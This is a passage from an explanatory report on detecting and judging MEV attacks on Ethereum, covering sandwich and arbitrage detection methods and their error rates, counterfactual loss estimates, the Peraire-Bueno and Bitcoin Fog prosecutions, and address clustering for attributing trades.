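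Sandwiches can have more than two attacking transactions. Chi and colleagues found one attack in which the attacker sent the first, fourth and sixth transactions and the victims sent the second, third and fifth. The fourth closed one sandwich and opened the next, and the amounts in the attacker's trades did not match. A rule from 2021, which later studies reused, counts a sandwich only if the attacker sells within 1% of the amount bought, so it would miss this attack. Such chains made up 1.1% of the sandwiches in Chi and colleagues' data, but their median profit was almost five times that of the other kinds. Another 13.1% had several victims between two attacking transactions. Wu excludes candidates with several victims from the main count.

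### A test for profit

Instead of matching amounts, Chi and colleagues tested whether the trader profited. Their program adds up what the trader gained or lost in each token, leaving out the exchanges and token contracts. If the trader gained one token and lost a little of another, the program converts the loss into the gained token at the exchange rates of the transaction's own swaps. If several routes connect the two tokens, it uses the one that makes the loss largest. The trade passes if no loss remains.

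For example, suppose a bot spends 1,000 USDC during a series of swaps, gets 997 back and gains 0.05 ETH. If the swaps imply a price of 2,000 USDC per ETH, the missing 3 USDC are worth 0.0015 ETH and the bot is 0.0485 ETH ahead. A rule that required the bot to recover every token in full would reject this trade.

To find arbitrages, the program draws each token as a point and each swap as an arrow, and accepts any loop that passes the profit test, whatever the order of the swaps. To find sandwiches, it collects every pair of transactions that surround a victim's swap and share a sender or contract. It merges pairs that share a transaction and tests the whole group for profit, so the six-transaction attack counts as one event.

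From Ethereum's launch to August 2023, the method found 6,331,851 arbitrages and 3,016,971 sandwiches among 2.07 billion transactions. Over the same blocks, it found 16.4% more arbitrages than an earlier dataset by Weintraub and colleagues, and 1.2% more sandwiches than the labelling service ZeroMEV. Most of the extra arbitrages came from the method's larger set of templates. Chi and colleagues examined 500 of the arbitrages that only their method had found, and attributed 81.6% to exchange formats that the older method could not read and about 15% to the older method's strict rules on amounts and order.

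### Error rates without ground truth

Chi and colleagues report false positive and false negative rates of at most 2.4%. They could not measure these rates directly, because nobody has ground truth (independent knowledge of what each trader really did) for Ethereum. Instead, they compared their labels with the two older datasets and checked samples of the disagreements by hand.

| Labels over the same blocks | Arbitrages | Sandwiches |
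| --- | --- | --- |
| Found by both methods | 3,216,654 | about 1,181,000 |
| Found only by Chi and colleagues | 693,790 | 84,944 |
| Found only by the older method | 141,717 | 70,088 |

They sampled 100 of the 70,088 sandwiches that only ZeroMEV had labelled. They judged 57 to be false, because different people had used the same public contract. Another 19 were probably real attacks that used several addresses, and in the other 24 the supposed attacker lost money. They treated these last two groups, 43% of the sample, as possible misses by their own method. Applying that rate to all 70,088 cases gives about 30,000 missed sandwiches, or 2.4% of their own total. They also checked 100 of the sandwiches that only their method had found, judged all to be real, and called its false positive rate negligible.

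For arbitrages, they counted all 24,669 extra detections they could not explain as false, which gives an error rate of 0.6%. They also missed 91,980 trades that seemed to make a profit but sent it to another address. Counting all of these as errors gives 2.4% again.

These upper limits cover only errors that a comparison of two methods can reveal. Nobody checked the millions of cases on which the methods agreed, and methods that share an assumption can make the same mistake. An attack that both methods missed does not appear in the table. The people who judged the samples read the same public records and applied their own definition of an attack.

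The comparison is more informative about ZeroMEV. If 57% of its 70,088 extra labels are false, about 40,000 of its sandwiches are wrongly labelled, or 3% of the total. It also missed most or all of the 84,944 sandwiches that only Chi and colleagues found. Mancino and Rezzoli took their candidate victims from ZeroMEV's labels, so their count of private sandwiches cannot include any victim that ZeroMEV missed.

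### Two tools on the same blocks

Brachmann ran MEV-Inspect, an open-source tool from Flashbots, on 600,000 blocks from the second half of 2023 and collected EigenPhi's labels for the same blocks. MEV-Inspect found 74,188 arbitrages and EigenPhi found 342,297. For liquidations, the counts were 426 and 940.

The tools also disagreed about profits. Brachmann picked transactions with some of the largest differences and worked through them by hand.

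| Transaction | MEV-Inspect | EigenPhi | By hand | Apparent cause |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Arbitrage through three pools | $297.72 | $0.08 | $0.01 | MEV-Inspect counted one of the bot's two purchases |
| Arbitrage between ETH and a dollar token | $1.54 | $60.83 | $61.28 | MEV-Inspect ignored $60 that the bot kept in the dollar token |
| Liquidation of a bitcoin debt | $47,986 | $3,716 | $3,758 | MEV-Inspect left out what the bot paid for the tokens that repaid the debt |
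| Liquidation with a flash loan | $1.87 | $167.09 | $0.61 | EigenPhi counted the collateral without subtracting the loan |

In the third case, MEV-Inspect had missed a swap. The pool's address was not on its list, and its decoder also failed because the last value in the input data was shorter than expected. Brachmann fixed the decoder and wrote a new profit rule for liquidations, which changed the result for 161 of the 426. Brachmann chose these cases for their size, so they show how the tools fail but not how often. EigenPhi was closer in three of the four, but it never published its algorithm and its public service closed in June 2026, so nobody outside the company can now find out why it labelled a trade as it did.

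Khayam and colleagues wrote an arbitrage detection program that records which contract called which during a transaction, so it can distinguish a swap from a transfer that only passes through an address. They define an arbitrage as a loop of transfers that starts and ends at one address, in the same asset, with more coming back than went out. They used the proof checker Rocq to prove that whenever their method reports an arbitrage, the transaction's transfers contain such a loop. A hand check of 500 transactions found no false positives among the confirmed arbitrages.

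The proof does not cover arbitrages that the method misses. The definition also ignores transaction fees, and it excludes a bot that ends with its profit in a different token, because valuing that profit would require outside prices. Readers can check the method's reasons for its labels, which they cannot do for EigenPhi's. In 220,000 blocks, the method confirmed 469,801 arbitrages. Its results had an 83.5% overlap with EigenPhi's labels, and EigenPhi had not reported 60,199 of the confirmed arbitrages.

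### When most trades are harmless

Even an accurate detector produces mostly false alarms if the thing it detects is rare. Suppose 1 trade in 1,000 is harmful, and a detector catches 95% of the harmful trades and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. Out of 100,000 trades, 100 are harmful and the detector catches 95 of them. It also flags 999 of the 99,900 harmless ones. Only 95 of its 1,094 alarms are right, or about 9%. In general:

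share of alarms that are right = s·p / (s·p + f·(1 − p))

Here p is the share of trades that are harmful, s is the share of harmful trades that the detector catches, and f is the share of harmless trades that it flags. In this example, f would have to fall from 1% to about 0.095% for half of the alarms to be right.

The 0.6% that Chi and colleagues report for arbitrages is the share of their labels that may be wrong, which already takes rarity into account, so it is not f. Their f must be far lower than 1%, because 1% of 2.07 billion transactions would be more than 20 million false labels, over twice the total number of labels they reported. It can be this low because few harmless trades meet all the conditions at once.

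The same conditions work less well where attacks are rarer. Gogol and colleagues searched for sandwiches on five rollups, which are faster networks built on top of Ethereum, from January to September 2025. These networks have no public mempool, and attackers can't fix the order of trades in a bundle. They estimate that an attacker's two trades would land one before and one after the victim's only 5 to 20% of the time. More than 95% of the groups of three trades that matched the basic pattern failed their economic checks, and the median result for the supposed attackers was a loss.

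The 95% figure is probably too high. The profit formula behind the checks implies that an attacker profits most when its first trade is half the size of the victim's. But in the pool from the earlier example, a bot that spent 50,000 USDC ahead of the 100,000 USDC order would gain about 4,930 USDC, compared with 9,502 USDC if it spent 100,000. A check based on this formula can therefore dismiss real attacks. The broader finding is still plausible, because coincidences make up a larger share of the matches when real attacks are rare.

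Heimbach and colleagues deal with coincidences by counting only bots that show the pattern persistently. This makes each label more reliable, but it leaves out anyone who attacks only once or twice.

### Bots with hidden code

Rules for sandwiches and arbitrages describe what a bot did in a trade. *Light into Darkness*, a paper by Luo, Li and colleagues at the 2026 NDSS security conference, examines how bots choose their trades, using the contracts and transactions of 2,052 Ethereum bots from 2023 and 2024. The contracts of 1,546 bots contained no trading strategy and only carried out instructions from a program elsewhere. The owners of another 334 had deliberately made their code hard to analyse.

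The researchers sorted the readable contracts into 20 strategies, such as taking a flash loan or checking for new tokens. They then ran the 172 that contained strategies through publicly available obscuring tools, producing 4,216 labelled training examples. For each example, they counted how often each machine instruction followed each of the others, and trained a neural network to recognise the strategies from these counts.

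They tested the network on obscured bots by checking 20 positive and 20 negative samples by hand for each strategy, 800 in all. It was right in 95.4% of them. This figure is hard to apply to the whole population, because half the samples were positive, while most bots don't use most of the strategies. One strategy checks the sender's address with a bit-shifting calculation. The network found it in 57 of the 334 obscured bots, but the hand check found 6 misses. The published error rates suggest that the 20 negative samples were bots in which the network had not found the strategy. If so, 6 misses in 20 would imply about 83 among the other 277 bots, more than the 57 the network found. Twenty samples are too few to make that estimate reliable, but the network could miss most cases of one strategy and still have high overall accuracy.

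Luo and colleagues also looked for the transactions that create opportunities for bots. They used software to find transaction features that often came before a bot's trade, then examined the resulting groups by hand. Three of the five types they found were large trades, trades in new tokens and trades with unusually high fees. A fourth was transactions that didn't check which blockchain they were running on, because bots can test these on a copy of the chain first.

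In the fifth type, a user's trade reverts because the price has moved too far, and the user immediately sends it again with a looser limit. A bot can use the failed transaction to predict the retry. In one case, a bot made 12.90 dollars from the second attempt. The researchers linked 269 sandwiches to such retries in the first half of 2023 and 9,315 in the second half of 2024.

These links are associations, and a user who retries in a hurry may also be trading a volatile token that would have attracted bots anyway. *The Origins of MEV* (2026) notes that the chain does not directly show which transaction caused an opportunity. The paper therefore tested its method against two references, the choices of independent bots and exact calculations of each transaction's contribution. Of 2,526 arbitrages from February 2026, the bots' choices covered 38.4% and the exact calculations only 12%.

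### Bots that search by trying

On Base and other rollups, a bot usually can't see orders before they execute. Many bots therefore send transactions that check prices as they run and trade only if they find a profit. Pahari, Messias and Ferreira Torres (2026) call this speculative search in *There Will Be Spam*. A bot that has calculated its trade in advance has to pass the token amounts to its contract in the transaction's input data, so the researchers search the input data of each successful arbitrage or liquidation for any of the amounts traded. If they find none, they label the trade speculative.

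A short number could match by chance, so they ignore amounts with fewer than m digits in hexadecimal (base 16), where

m ≥ log₁₆(L / f)

L is the number of hexadecimal digits in the input data, and f is the accepted risk of a chance match, set at one in a million. When L is 440, m is 8.

Between September 2023 and July 2025, the test classified 9,370 of 10,769 bots on Base as speculative, compared with 582 of 1,845 on Ethereum. The bots on Base completed about 14.5 million trades and sent 716 million transactions that had no effect except paying fees, a success rate of 2%. Base records nearly all unsuccessful attempts, whereas most on Ethereum never reach a block. Earlier studies looked for such attempts only among bots already known to have completed an arbitrage. Pahari and colleagues found that 41% of the transactions on Base that had no effect except paying fees came from outside the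 groups of arbitrage and liquidation bots that the earlier methods identify.

The test fails if a bot encrypts or disguises its input data, because the test can't recognise the amounts in the data and the bot looks speculative. Pahari and colleagues expect this to be uncommon because it costs extra, but their Ethereum results leave some doubt. Speculative arbitrage bots on Base reuse the same input data in 55% of their transactions on average, as expected of bots that keep repeating the same search. On Ethereum, the bots classed as speculative reuse it in only 4%, and their input data are longer than those of the other bots. Pahari and colleagues suggest that these bots send their trading instructions in the input data, but disguised amounts would produce the same pattern.

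Wu and Öz, in *To Wait or To Probe*, used different evidence for Base. They replayed 359,752 successful arbitrages from June 2025 to February 2026 and noted which pools each transaction checked before it traded. If a bot checked many pools and traded in only a few, it was searching as it ran. If it checked none, it had chosen its route beforehand. A third group checked only the pools it then used, so those bots could have done either. They made about 41% of all successful arbitrages.

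A failed attempt looks the same on the chain whether a bot lost a race for a trade it had already found or searched and found nothing. Wu and Öz could therefore classify bots only by their successes, and they classified 986 million failed attempts by how the same bots behaved when they succeeded.

### Attacks outside the pattern

Detection works best when an attack takes place within one block, uses one address or contract, and ends in a visible profit. Analysts can then check every condition against the record, and two independent methods will usually agree. In Chi and colleagues' comparison, two methods agreed on about 88% of the sandwich attacks that either one found.

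An attacker can avoid detection by failing to meet any one of these conditions. The five-step rule misses a sandwich whose two halves come from unrelated addresses. It also misses the bot on Base that traded before and after three wallets' regular sales, because that bot always traded in separate blocks. Analysts can drop conditions to catch such cases, but each one they drop makes the rule flag more harmless trades, which worsens the base-rate problem.

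An attacker can also replace the trades that a rule looks for. Luo and colleagues studied a bot called Jared, the highest earner of its time, whose owner abandoned it in August 2024 and started a successor. The successor begins its sandwich by depositing both tokens in the pool, as an ordinary investor would, and then swaps. After the victim's trade, it withdraws the deposits instead of swapping back, so a rule that requires a final swap in the opposite direction misses the attack. Luo and colleagues discovered the new method because they were already examining this owner's bots.

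## From a recorded trade to a judgement of harm

A detection rule can establish that three swaps form a sandwich, but not that anyone did wrong. That judgement requires three more findings, and often a fourth. Someone must have ended up with less than they would otherwise have had. The suspected trader must have caused that loss. The trader's conduct must have broken a law, a contract or some other standard that applied to the trader. Many standards, including most criminal laws, also require a finding about what the trader knew and was trying to do.

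The blockchain record supports some of these findings much better than others. An analyst can often compute a loss exactly. Its cause is harder to establish because it depends partly on what other traders would have done. The standard for judging the trade comes from outside the chain, and the best evidence of purpose is usually in the operator's private messages.

### Replaying the block without the bot

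A loss is the difference between two outcomes, and the chain records only one of them. The other is a counterfactual, the outcome if something had been different. On a blockchain, an analyst can often compute it by running the victim's transaction again from the balances just before the bot's first trade, without the bot's transactions. The loss is

L = y(without the bot) − y(recorded)

where y is the number of tokens the victim receives. In the sandwich worked through earlier, this is 47.62 − 43.29 = 4.33 ETH. Leaving out only the bot's final sale would change nothing for the victim, who has already traded by then, so the whole loss comes from the bot's first purchase.

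The replay gives the right answer if everything that affects the victim's price is on the chain and the rest of the block would have stayed as it was. The first condition holds for a swap in an automated market maker, whose formula uses only the reserves. The second is an assumption about other traders, and the answer changes with it:

| What would have happened without the bot | ETH the victim receives | Loss due to the bot |
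| --- | --- | --- |
| Nobody trades ahead of the victim | 47.62 | 4.33 |
| An unrelated buyer spends 50,000 USDC first | 45.38 | 2.09 |
| A rival bot makes the same sandwich | 43.29 | 0 |

The last row is realistic, because searchers bid against each other for the same victims. If the winner had been offline, the runner-up might have taken its place, and by that measure the winner cost the victim nothing. Few people would accept this as a defence. The first row is the right one for measuring what sandwiching costs traders, and the last for predicting what a ban on one bot would achieve. An analyst needs the losing bids and blocks to find out whether there was a runner-up, and these are not on the chain.

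Converting the loss to dollars also requires a price from elsewhere. Suppose ETH sells for 2,000 dollars on every other exchange. The victim's missing 4.33 ETH are then worth 8,658 dollars, but the bot gained 9,502. The other 844 dollars come from the arbitrageur who next brings the pool back into line with the market. Ignoring fees, that trader would have earned 4,762 dollars without the sandwich but earns 3,918 after it. ESMA's *Maximal Extractable Value* (2025), a report by the European Union's securities regulator, calls MEV a zero-sum game in which an individual user usually bears the cost. Even where that is true, the size of a bot's gain doesn't establish who lost money or how much each person lost.

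### A loss that the winner did not cause

According to trade-press reports, a trader lost about 2 million dollars in July 2026 when a router sent an order through a pool with small reserves. The block's builder then took the resulting arbitrage. The apparent match between the builder's gain and the trader's loss isn't enough to blame the builder, as a smaller, invented example shows.

Suppose a pool holds 10 ETH and 20,000 USDC, and ETH costs 2,000 dollars everywhere else. A router sends a trader's 100,000 USDC to this pool to buy ETH. The trader receives 8.33 ETH, worth 16,667 dollars, and so loses 83,333 dollars. An arbitrageur then buys 8.33 ETH elsewhere for 16,667 dollars, sells them to the pool for 100,000 USDC and gains 83,333 dollars. The arbitrageur's gain equals the trader's loss, but the route caused that loss. If an analyst replays the block without the arbitrageur, the trader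 still gets 8.33 ETH, and the 83,333 dollars stay with the people who had deposited tokens in the pool.

On the reported facts, the builder was competing for money the trader had already lost. That conclusion would change if the builder had arranged for the order to go to this pool, for example by paying the router's operator. The router's logs would show which pools it compared and why it chose this one, and the wallet's records would show whether the trader had confirmed a warning about the price.

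One form of manipulation would be visible on the chain. ESMA describes a type of sandwich attack in which the attacker withdraws reserves from a pool just before the victim's trade, so that the trade moves the price further, and returns them afterwards. An analyst should therefore check whether the pool had been thin all along or became thin just before the trade.

### Theft, rescue or a copied transaction

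The trade press also reported that a bot called Yoink front-ran a thief in September 2026 and took 7.7 million dollars in rsETH, a token that represents deposited ETH. If the thief's transaction would otherwise have succeeded, the owner would have lost the tokens anyway. As with the rival bot in the table, removing Yoink would change only who took them. Whether Yoink's transaction was a rescue or a second theft depends on what its operator intended and did next.

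The operator may have had no specific intention when the trade ran. Some front-running bots simulate every pending transaction and copy any that would make money for its sender, substituting their own address. This method works without distinguishing theft from arbitrage. If Yoink works this way, its operator could not have formed an intention towards the owner until after noticing the money. The useful evidence would then be any standing instructions for such windfalls, the operator's messages, and how soon the operator contacted the owner. The chain would record a return of the tokens, but might not show the reason for it.

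The sBOLD case involves more parties. K3 Capital runs sBOLD, a vault, which is a contract that pools deposits to earn a return. On 18 November 2026, the vault lost 3.42 million dollars in about eight minutes through a fault in how it handled permissions. Radar Digital's *Ethereum* (2026) reports the blockchain analysis firm Bitquery's breakdown of where the money went. The wallet behind the original exploit and a second wallet it had funded received about 520,000 dollars. One bot copied the exploit and withdrew 1.91 million dollars, or 56% of the total. The competing bots paid block builders about 1.78 million dollars for priority, including as much as 44 ETH in a single block.

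K3 Capital later reported that the builders had passed practically all of the 1.78 million on to the recipients of validators' fees, although from these figures alone they appear to have gained more than three times as much as the original attacker. Radar Digital notes that there is no evidence that they took part deliberately. Builders' software selects the best-paying transactions, so accepting a high bid doesn't show that a builder knew where the money came from. An internal alert, or a decision to keep accepting bids after someone had recognised the theft, would be better evidence that a builder knew.

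The copying bot is harder to judge. A replay could show whether another bot would have drained the same money in the same block, but not what would have happened over eight minutes, or about 40 blocks. With fewer bots competing, the money might have left more slowly, and K3 Capital might have suspended the vault while some was still there, depending on when its staff noticed. Reading the record also took more than one attempt. CoinLab's *K3 Capital pauses sBOLD after exploit drains about $3.42M* (2026) notes that Bitquery's transaction count and account of the mechanism differed from the first alert.

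K3 Capital has offered a reward of 15% of any money returned. That makes a later return ambiguous, since an operator might have planned a rescue from the start or might prefer a safe 15% to a disputed 100%. High bids are ambiguous too, because a rescuer also has to outbid the thief's other competitors. An agreement with K3 Capital from before the attack, or a prompt message to the firm before it announced the reward, would be evidence of a planned rescue.

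Transactions occasionally include a statement of purpose. In September 2026, somebody withdrew 3,998.5 bitcoin, worth about 320 million dollars, from the Liquid Network, a blockchain linked to Bitcoin. The transaction included the message "we are whitehats. contact us on chain". Whitehats are security researchers who look for faults to get them fixed. But anyone can write such a message, and a thief might do so to gain time to negotiate. White reports in *Blockstream pauses Liquid Network* that, as of 6 September, the network's developer, Blockstream, had said only that it was trying to contact the "purported white-hat hackers".

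### The prosecution of the Peraire-Bueno brothers

In April 2023, the brothers Anton and James Peraire-Bueno took about $25 million from sandwich bots in roughly 12 seconds. The transactions were public, and the court case depended on how to interpret them.

The brothers ran a validator. *The 12-Second Relay Bug Behind the MIT MEV Acquittal* (Chowdhary, 2026) explains, from the judge's opinion, that they sent eight transactions as bait and the bots built sandwiches around them. Relays are supposed to withhold a block's contents until the proposer signs its header, a summary of the block. The brothers' validator signed a header with two important fields set to zero. The relay, Ultrasound, didn't check those fields and handed over the contents. The brothers could then replace some of the transactions with their own. Prosecutors showed the jury one bot that had paid 2.3 million USDC for Shiba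 Inu tokens worth $8.25 before the brothers interrupted its sequence of trades.

The US Department of Justice charged the brothers in May 2024 with wire fraud and with conspiracy to commit wire fraud and money laundering. According to Unchained's *Mistrial declared after MEV brothers accused of 25 million exploit*, prosecutors at the trial in Manhattan described a "bait and switch" by people posing as legitimate validators. The defence compared the brothers' conduct to stealing a base in baseball, which the rules allow.

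The sides also argued about purpose. Prosecutors said the brothers had plotted for months, which helps to show that they meant to take the bots' money, but not that they thought it was illegal. DL News reports that the sides clashed in court over "mens rea", the state of mind that a crime requires, after prosecutors said the brothers could be guilty "even if they didn't know" their actions were illegal. A reader of the blocks might infer the plan from its precision, but would need other evidence of what the brothers believed about the law.

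The trial lasted three weeks. The jurors could not agree after three days of deliberation, and Judge Jessica Clarke declared a mistrial on 7 November 2025, as Bloomberg Law's *MIT Grad Brothers Fraud Jury Unable to Reach a Verdict* (2025) reported. Three days later, prosecutors asked for a new trial as early as February 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *MIT Crypto Brothers Should Face New Trial Next Year, US Says* (2025). No second trial took place, and on 16 November 2026 Clarke acquitted both brothers and directed the clerk to close the case.

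Wire fraud requires a material misrepresentation, meaning a false statement that could influence the person who receives it. Clarke found that the zeroed fields "had no effect on the behavior of its recipient", because the relay never looked at them. Her reasoning also uses a counterfactual, that the relay would still have released the block if the brothers had filled in the two fields correctly. Checking this requires knowing how the relay's software worked, which replaying the block's transactions would not reveal.

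Clarke also found that the brothers' bait transactions were not false statements and pointed out that no regulated market's rules had banned such behaviour, according to *US judge acquits MIT-educated brothers in $25 million cryptocurrency heist case*, a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post. *Code is Law* (Toon, 2026) quotes her description of Ethereum as a "trustless, highly adversarial environment with no terms of use". Clarke compared the case with that of Avraham Eisenberg, who exploited the trading platform Mango Markets in 2022 and whose convictions a court overturned on similar grounds.

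In acquitting the brothers, Clarke decided only that the evidence, even read as favorably to the government as possible, could not support these charges. She wrote that the question was not whether the conduct was "right or moral, or even whether it violated uncharged crimes". The brothers' scheme had still caused the bots' operators to lose the money. The prosecution failed to establish that the scheme was wrongful under one particular definition of fraud.

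### Is sandwiching market abuse?

The court did not have to decide whether the bots' own trading was lawful, because the bots' operators were the alleged victims, not the defendants. Before the trial, ESMA had compared the brothers' scheme to a sandwich attack on a sandwich attack, and worried that the prosecution would make ordinary sandwich attacks look legitimate.

ESMA's case against harmful MEV starts from ordinary financial markets, where front-running is unlawful because it exploits non-public information and violates an intermediary's duty to its clients. ESMA rejects the claim by defenders of MEV that this concept doesn't apply to blockchain transactions because they are public. Some people still see users' orders earlier or more clearly than everyone else. They include those who run trading apps, the computers and private relays that receive orders, and the computers that users'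 software queries for blockchain data. A proposer also has a temporary monopoly over the contents and order of a block. Many users don't know that the mempool exposes their orders, or that a wallet provider may be paid to send their orders to particular firms.

This argument is strongest for attacks on private orders, where somebody may have misused access that the user gave them for another reason. It is weaker for a sandwich on a public order. Frontier Research, cited in ESMA's report, classifies on-chain sandwiching as a strategy for which public information is sufficient, and a searcher who reads the mempool isn't the victim's broker. A better reason to call it abuse is that the first trade manipulates the price against the victim, whether or not the order was private. The record is good evidence of this when one transaction bundle contains both of the bot's trades and the pair makes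 money only because the victim trades in between. A high fee alone is much weaker evidence because, as ESMA points out, someone who bids more may simply be in a hurry.

Coin Center's *Amicus Brief in Support of Peraire-Bueno’s Objections to “Honest Validator” Theory* makes the fullest argument on the other side. Coin Center, an advocacy group for cryptocurrency users and developers, wrote it to oppose the prosecution's theory that the brothers had defrauded others by failing to act as honest validators. It argues that "honest" in Ethereum means only that a validator follows the protocol's mathematical rules. Software can check whether a validator has followed them without considering its motives, and everyone expects participants to seek as much profit as the rules allow. In its view, the bots' operators had joined the same contest and lost. The law has long recognised harm without legal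 injury, such as the loss a business suffers when a competitor beats it. Coin Center also argues that criminal law must give fair notice, and that no validator could have foreseen a felony charge for conduct that the protocol itself anticipates.

Coin Center says that the brothers broke no consensus rule, although their validator signed two conflicting blocks and the protocol automatically "slashed" it, taking part of its deposit. It treats the penalty as a cost that validators can weigh against the expected gain. But the penalty could also be a punishment for doing something forbidden, and the software would deduct the same amount either way. Prosecutors seem to have addressed this question in their closing statement, with an analogy about an airline passenger whose bag is overweight. Blockworks' *Reasoning by analogy* quotes the analogy but finds it unclear whether the airline is supposed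 to be Ethereum.

The zeroed header was also a message to a relay. Relays operate outside Ethereum's rules, so those rules can't establish what a validator may send to one. Clarke's remark about "no terms of use" matters more here than the protocol's definition of honesty. If a relay's operator required validators to accept terms that banned false headers, the same conduct could at least be a breach of contract, although the blocks would look the same.

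Coin Center also relies on industry custom, but courts can demand more than an industry's usual practice. In *The T.J. Hooper*, an American court held a tug owner liable because its tugs lacked working radio receivers, although many others in the trade had none. Coin Center replies that radios were already spreading, whereas the prosecution's standard contradicted what validators did. Yet it also says that norms were still "emerging" in April 2023, seven months after validators replaced miners. Unsettled norms support the complaint about fair notice, but they are poor evidence that the community had accepted this conduct.

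The argument from open rules is even weaker for ordinary users. A trader who sets a slippage tolerance has agreed to accept a minimum amount, and a sandwich can leave them with exactly that. But someone who sells a house at auction with a reserve price hasn't agreed to let the bidders conspire to hold the price down to it. The signed limit proves that the trader would accept the result if the market moved. Whether they also accepted that somebody might move the market against them depends on what their wallet showed them and what they understood. Coin Center, which doesn't defend sandwiching on moral grounds, says that exploiting ordinary users "may be detestable but is also not a crime".

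Regulators have mostly avoided giving a general answer on whether MEV is abusive. The EU's Markets in Crypto-Assets Regulation (MiCA) doesn't mention MEV and isn't meant to address decentralised finance directly. In a 2024 consultation quoted in Ledger Insights' *Does the EU's MiCA law ban MEV crypto transactions?*, ESMA named MEV as an example of activity that "may suggest the existence of market abuse". In its 2025 report, ESMA was more cautious and called for more analysis based on robust evidence. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority wrote in 2024 that deciding whether some types of MEV are abusive requires an understanding of their context, incentives and outcomes. IOSCO, the international body for securities regulators, recommended in 2023 that regulators evaluate whether the people responsible for a service can identify, disclose and, where practicable, reduce MEV.

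MiCA requires the firms it regulates to report any "reasonable suspicion" about transactions or about how the ledger functions, and ESMA says this may require them to detect and report MEV. Suspicion is a much lower standard than a jury needs, and a replay that shows a loss and a matching pair of trades could meet it. But the duty applies to regulated firms, such as company-run exchanges. If a sandwich bot's operator trades directly with a smart contract, there may be no such firm to file the report.

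## Who acted: operators, programs and AI agents

Even when an analyst can prove that a trade harmed someone, the blockchain links the trade only to an address. To find out who acted, the analyst has to determine which other addresses the same operator controls, whether a person or a program sent the transaction, and whether an AI model decided on the trade. Answering one of these questions doesn't answer the others. For example, a firm may run one conventional program from forty addresses. A person may ask a language model for advice and then approve every trade by hand. An AI agent may trade from an address that its owner also uses to pay friends.

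### Linking addresses in Bitcoin

Address clustering means inferring that several addresses have the same operator. Its best-known rules come from Bitcoin, where a single payment often exposes several of the payer's addresses.

Bitcoin records the funds at an address as separate amounts from earlier payments, not as a running balance. The owner must spend each amount whole, like a banknote. Suppose someone has 3 bitcoins at address A and 2 at address B, and wants to pay a shop 4. Their wallet creates one transaction that spends both amounts and must be signed with the keys of A and B. The transaction sends 4 bitcoins to the shop's address, C, and returns 1 bitcoin in change, usually to a new address, D.

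A and B probably have the same owner, because both keys signed the transaction. D probably belongs to that owner too, if an outsider can tell the change from the payment. A common clue is that D has never appeared before, while the shop has already used C for other customers. If D later pays for something jointly with another address, E, that address joins the cluster too.

In 2013, Meiklejohn, Pomarole and colleagues, in *A Fistful of Bitcoins*, applied this approach to a blockchain with about 12 million addresses. To get ground truth, they made 344 transactions with mining pools, wallet services, exchanges, shops and gambling sites. They knew which address in each transaction was theirs, so the other had to be the service's. They could then label the whole cluster containing that address. This kind of ground truth can reveal a cluster that wrongly joins two exchanges, but not one that wrongly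 joins two private individuals.

Both clues can mislead. Some privacy tools let strangers sign one transaction together, so their addresses look like one person's. A shop may create a fresh address for every customer, which makes C look as new as D. An analyst who mistakes C for the change address will put the customer and the shop in one cluster, along with every address the shop later spends from together with C.

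Small error rates therefore matter more for clusters than for single links. Joining n addresses takes at least n − 1 links. If each link has a probability e of being wrong, and the errors are independent, then

P(no wrong link) = (1 − e)ⁿ⁻¹

With e at 1%, a cluster of 300 addresses has about a 95% chance of containing at least one wrong link. Real errors aren't independent, but the example shows why a rule that is right 99% of the time can still produce unreliable clusters.

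For years nobody had good figures for how often the rules for clustering Bitcoin addresses were wrong. Möser and Narayanan (2021), in *Resurrecting Address Clustering in Bitcoin*, wrote that analysts had not rigorously evaluated the rules they were using. They used blockchain data to build a set of transactions with known change outputs, which return leftover bitcoin to the sender, then tested the existing rules on it and developed new ones. Blockchain data can confirm which output was change only if the sender's later activity revealed it, so careful senders are probably missing from the test.

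Forensic practice reflects these doubts. According to *Improved Bitcoin simulation model and address heuristic method* (2025), investigators mainly use clusters as guidance rather than standalone evidence, and usually combine them with off-chain data and other signs of how the addresses behave. A cluster also does not include its owner's name. Meiklejohn and colleagues argued that an agency with subpoena power could often find it, because large sums tend to pass through a few exchanges, which can identify their customers.

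### The Bitcoin Fog case

Clustering was challenged in the American prosecution of Roman Sterlingov, a Swedish national accused of running the mixer Bitcoin Fog. A mixer pools many users' bitcoins and pays out different ones, so that outsiders can't match deposits to withdrawals. The journalists L33tz and Baydakova reported that, according to the government, Bitcoin Fog processed close to $336 million.

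Part of the expert evidence relied on Reactor, a commercial program from the analysis firm Chainalysis that groups addresses and labels the groups. The defence disputed its reliability. In American federal courts, a judge decides whether a jury may hear such evidence by asking, among other things, whether the method is testable, has a known error rate, has been peer reviewed and is accepted in its field. The multi-signature rule meets these criteria reasonably well. A proprietary program is harder to assess because it may combine that rule with others that outsiders can't inspect.

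The judge admitted the testimony. In 2024 the jury found Sterlingov guilty of conspiracy to commit money laundering and of money transmission offences, and he received a 12.5-year sentence. The appeals court for the District of Columbia later upheld the conviction. According to Law360's *DC Circ. Backs Bitcoin Fog Crypto Mixer Conviction*, the court found that the government's forensic evidence was reliable enough to link Sterlingov to the service.

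The ruling is weak evidence about clustering in general. A court decides whether evidence is good enough for a jury to weigh alongside everything else in one case. It doesn't estimate how often a program groups addresses wrongly, which a monitor applying the program to thousands of addresses needs to know.

### Linking addresses on Ethereum

The Bitcoin rules don't carry over to Ethereum. An Ethereum account has a running balance, so an ordinary payment comes from one address and produces no change. Analysts have to rely on habits instead:

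| Pattern | Why it suggests one owner | How it can mislead |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Two addresses send money to the same exchange deposit address | Exchanges usually give each customer a separate deposit address | One person may be paying another directly into an exchange account |
| Many addresses collect a free token (an "airdrop") and pass it to one address | People use extra addresses to claim more than their share | The receiving address may belong to a buyer |
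| One address authorises another ordinary address to spend its tokens | Few people give a stranger that permission | The owner may have fallen for a scam |

An operator who knows these rules can avoid them, for example by using separate exchange accounts. A cluster can therefore be too small as well as too large, and two addresses with no visible link may still have the same owner.

Analysts can also link bots by their code and account history, as Heimbach and colleagues did when they attributed seven sandwich bots to one probable operator. Another common clue is the first funder. A new address needs ETH to pay its first fee, and the address that sent that ETH may belong to the same operator. But exchanges also send withdrawals from ordinary addresses, so two strangers who withdrew their first ETH from the same exchange would share a funder. Analysts have to exclude exchange addresses before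 they treat a shared funder as evidence of a common operator. The same difficulty affects attempts to count the operators behind block builders.

### Program or person

*Detecting Financial Bots on the Ethereum Blockchain* (Niedermayer, Saggese and Haslhofer, 2024) defines a bot as an address that has sent at least one transaction without human oversight. Under this definition, an address is a bot if a script sends one order from it unsupervised, even if a person makes every other trade by hand.

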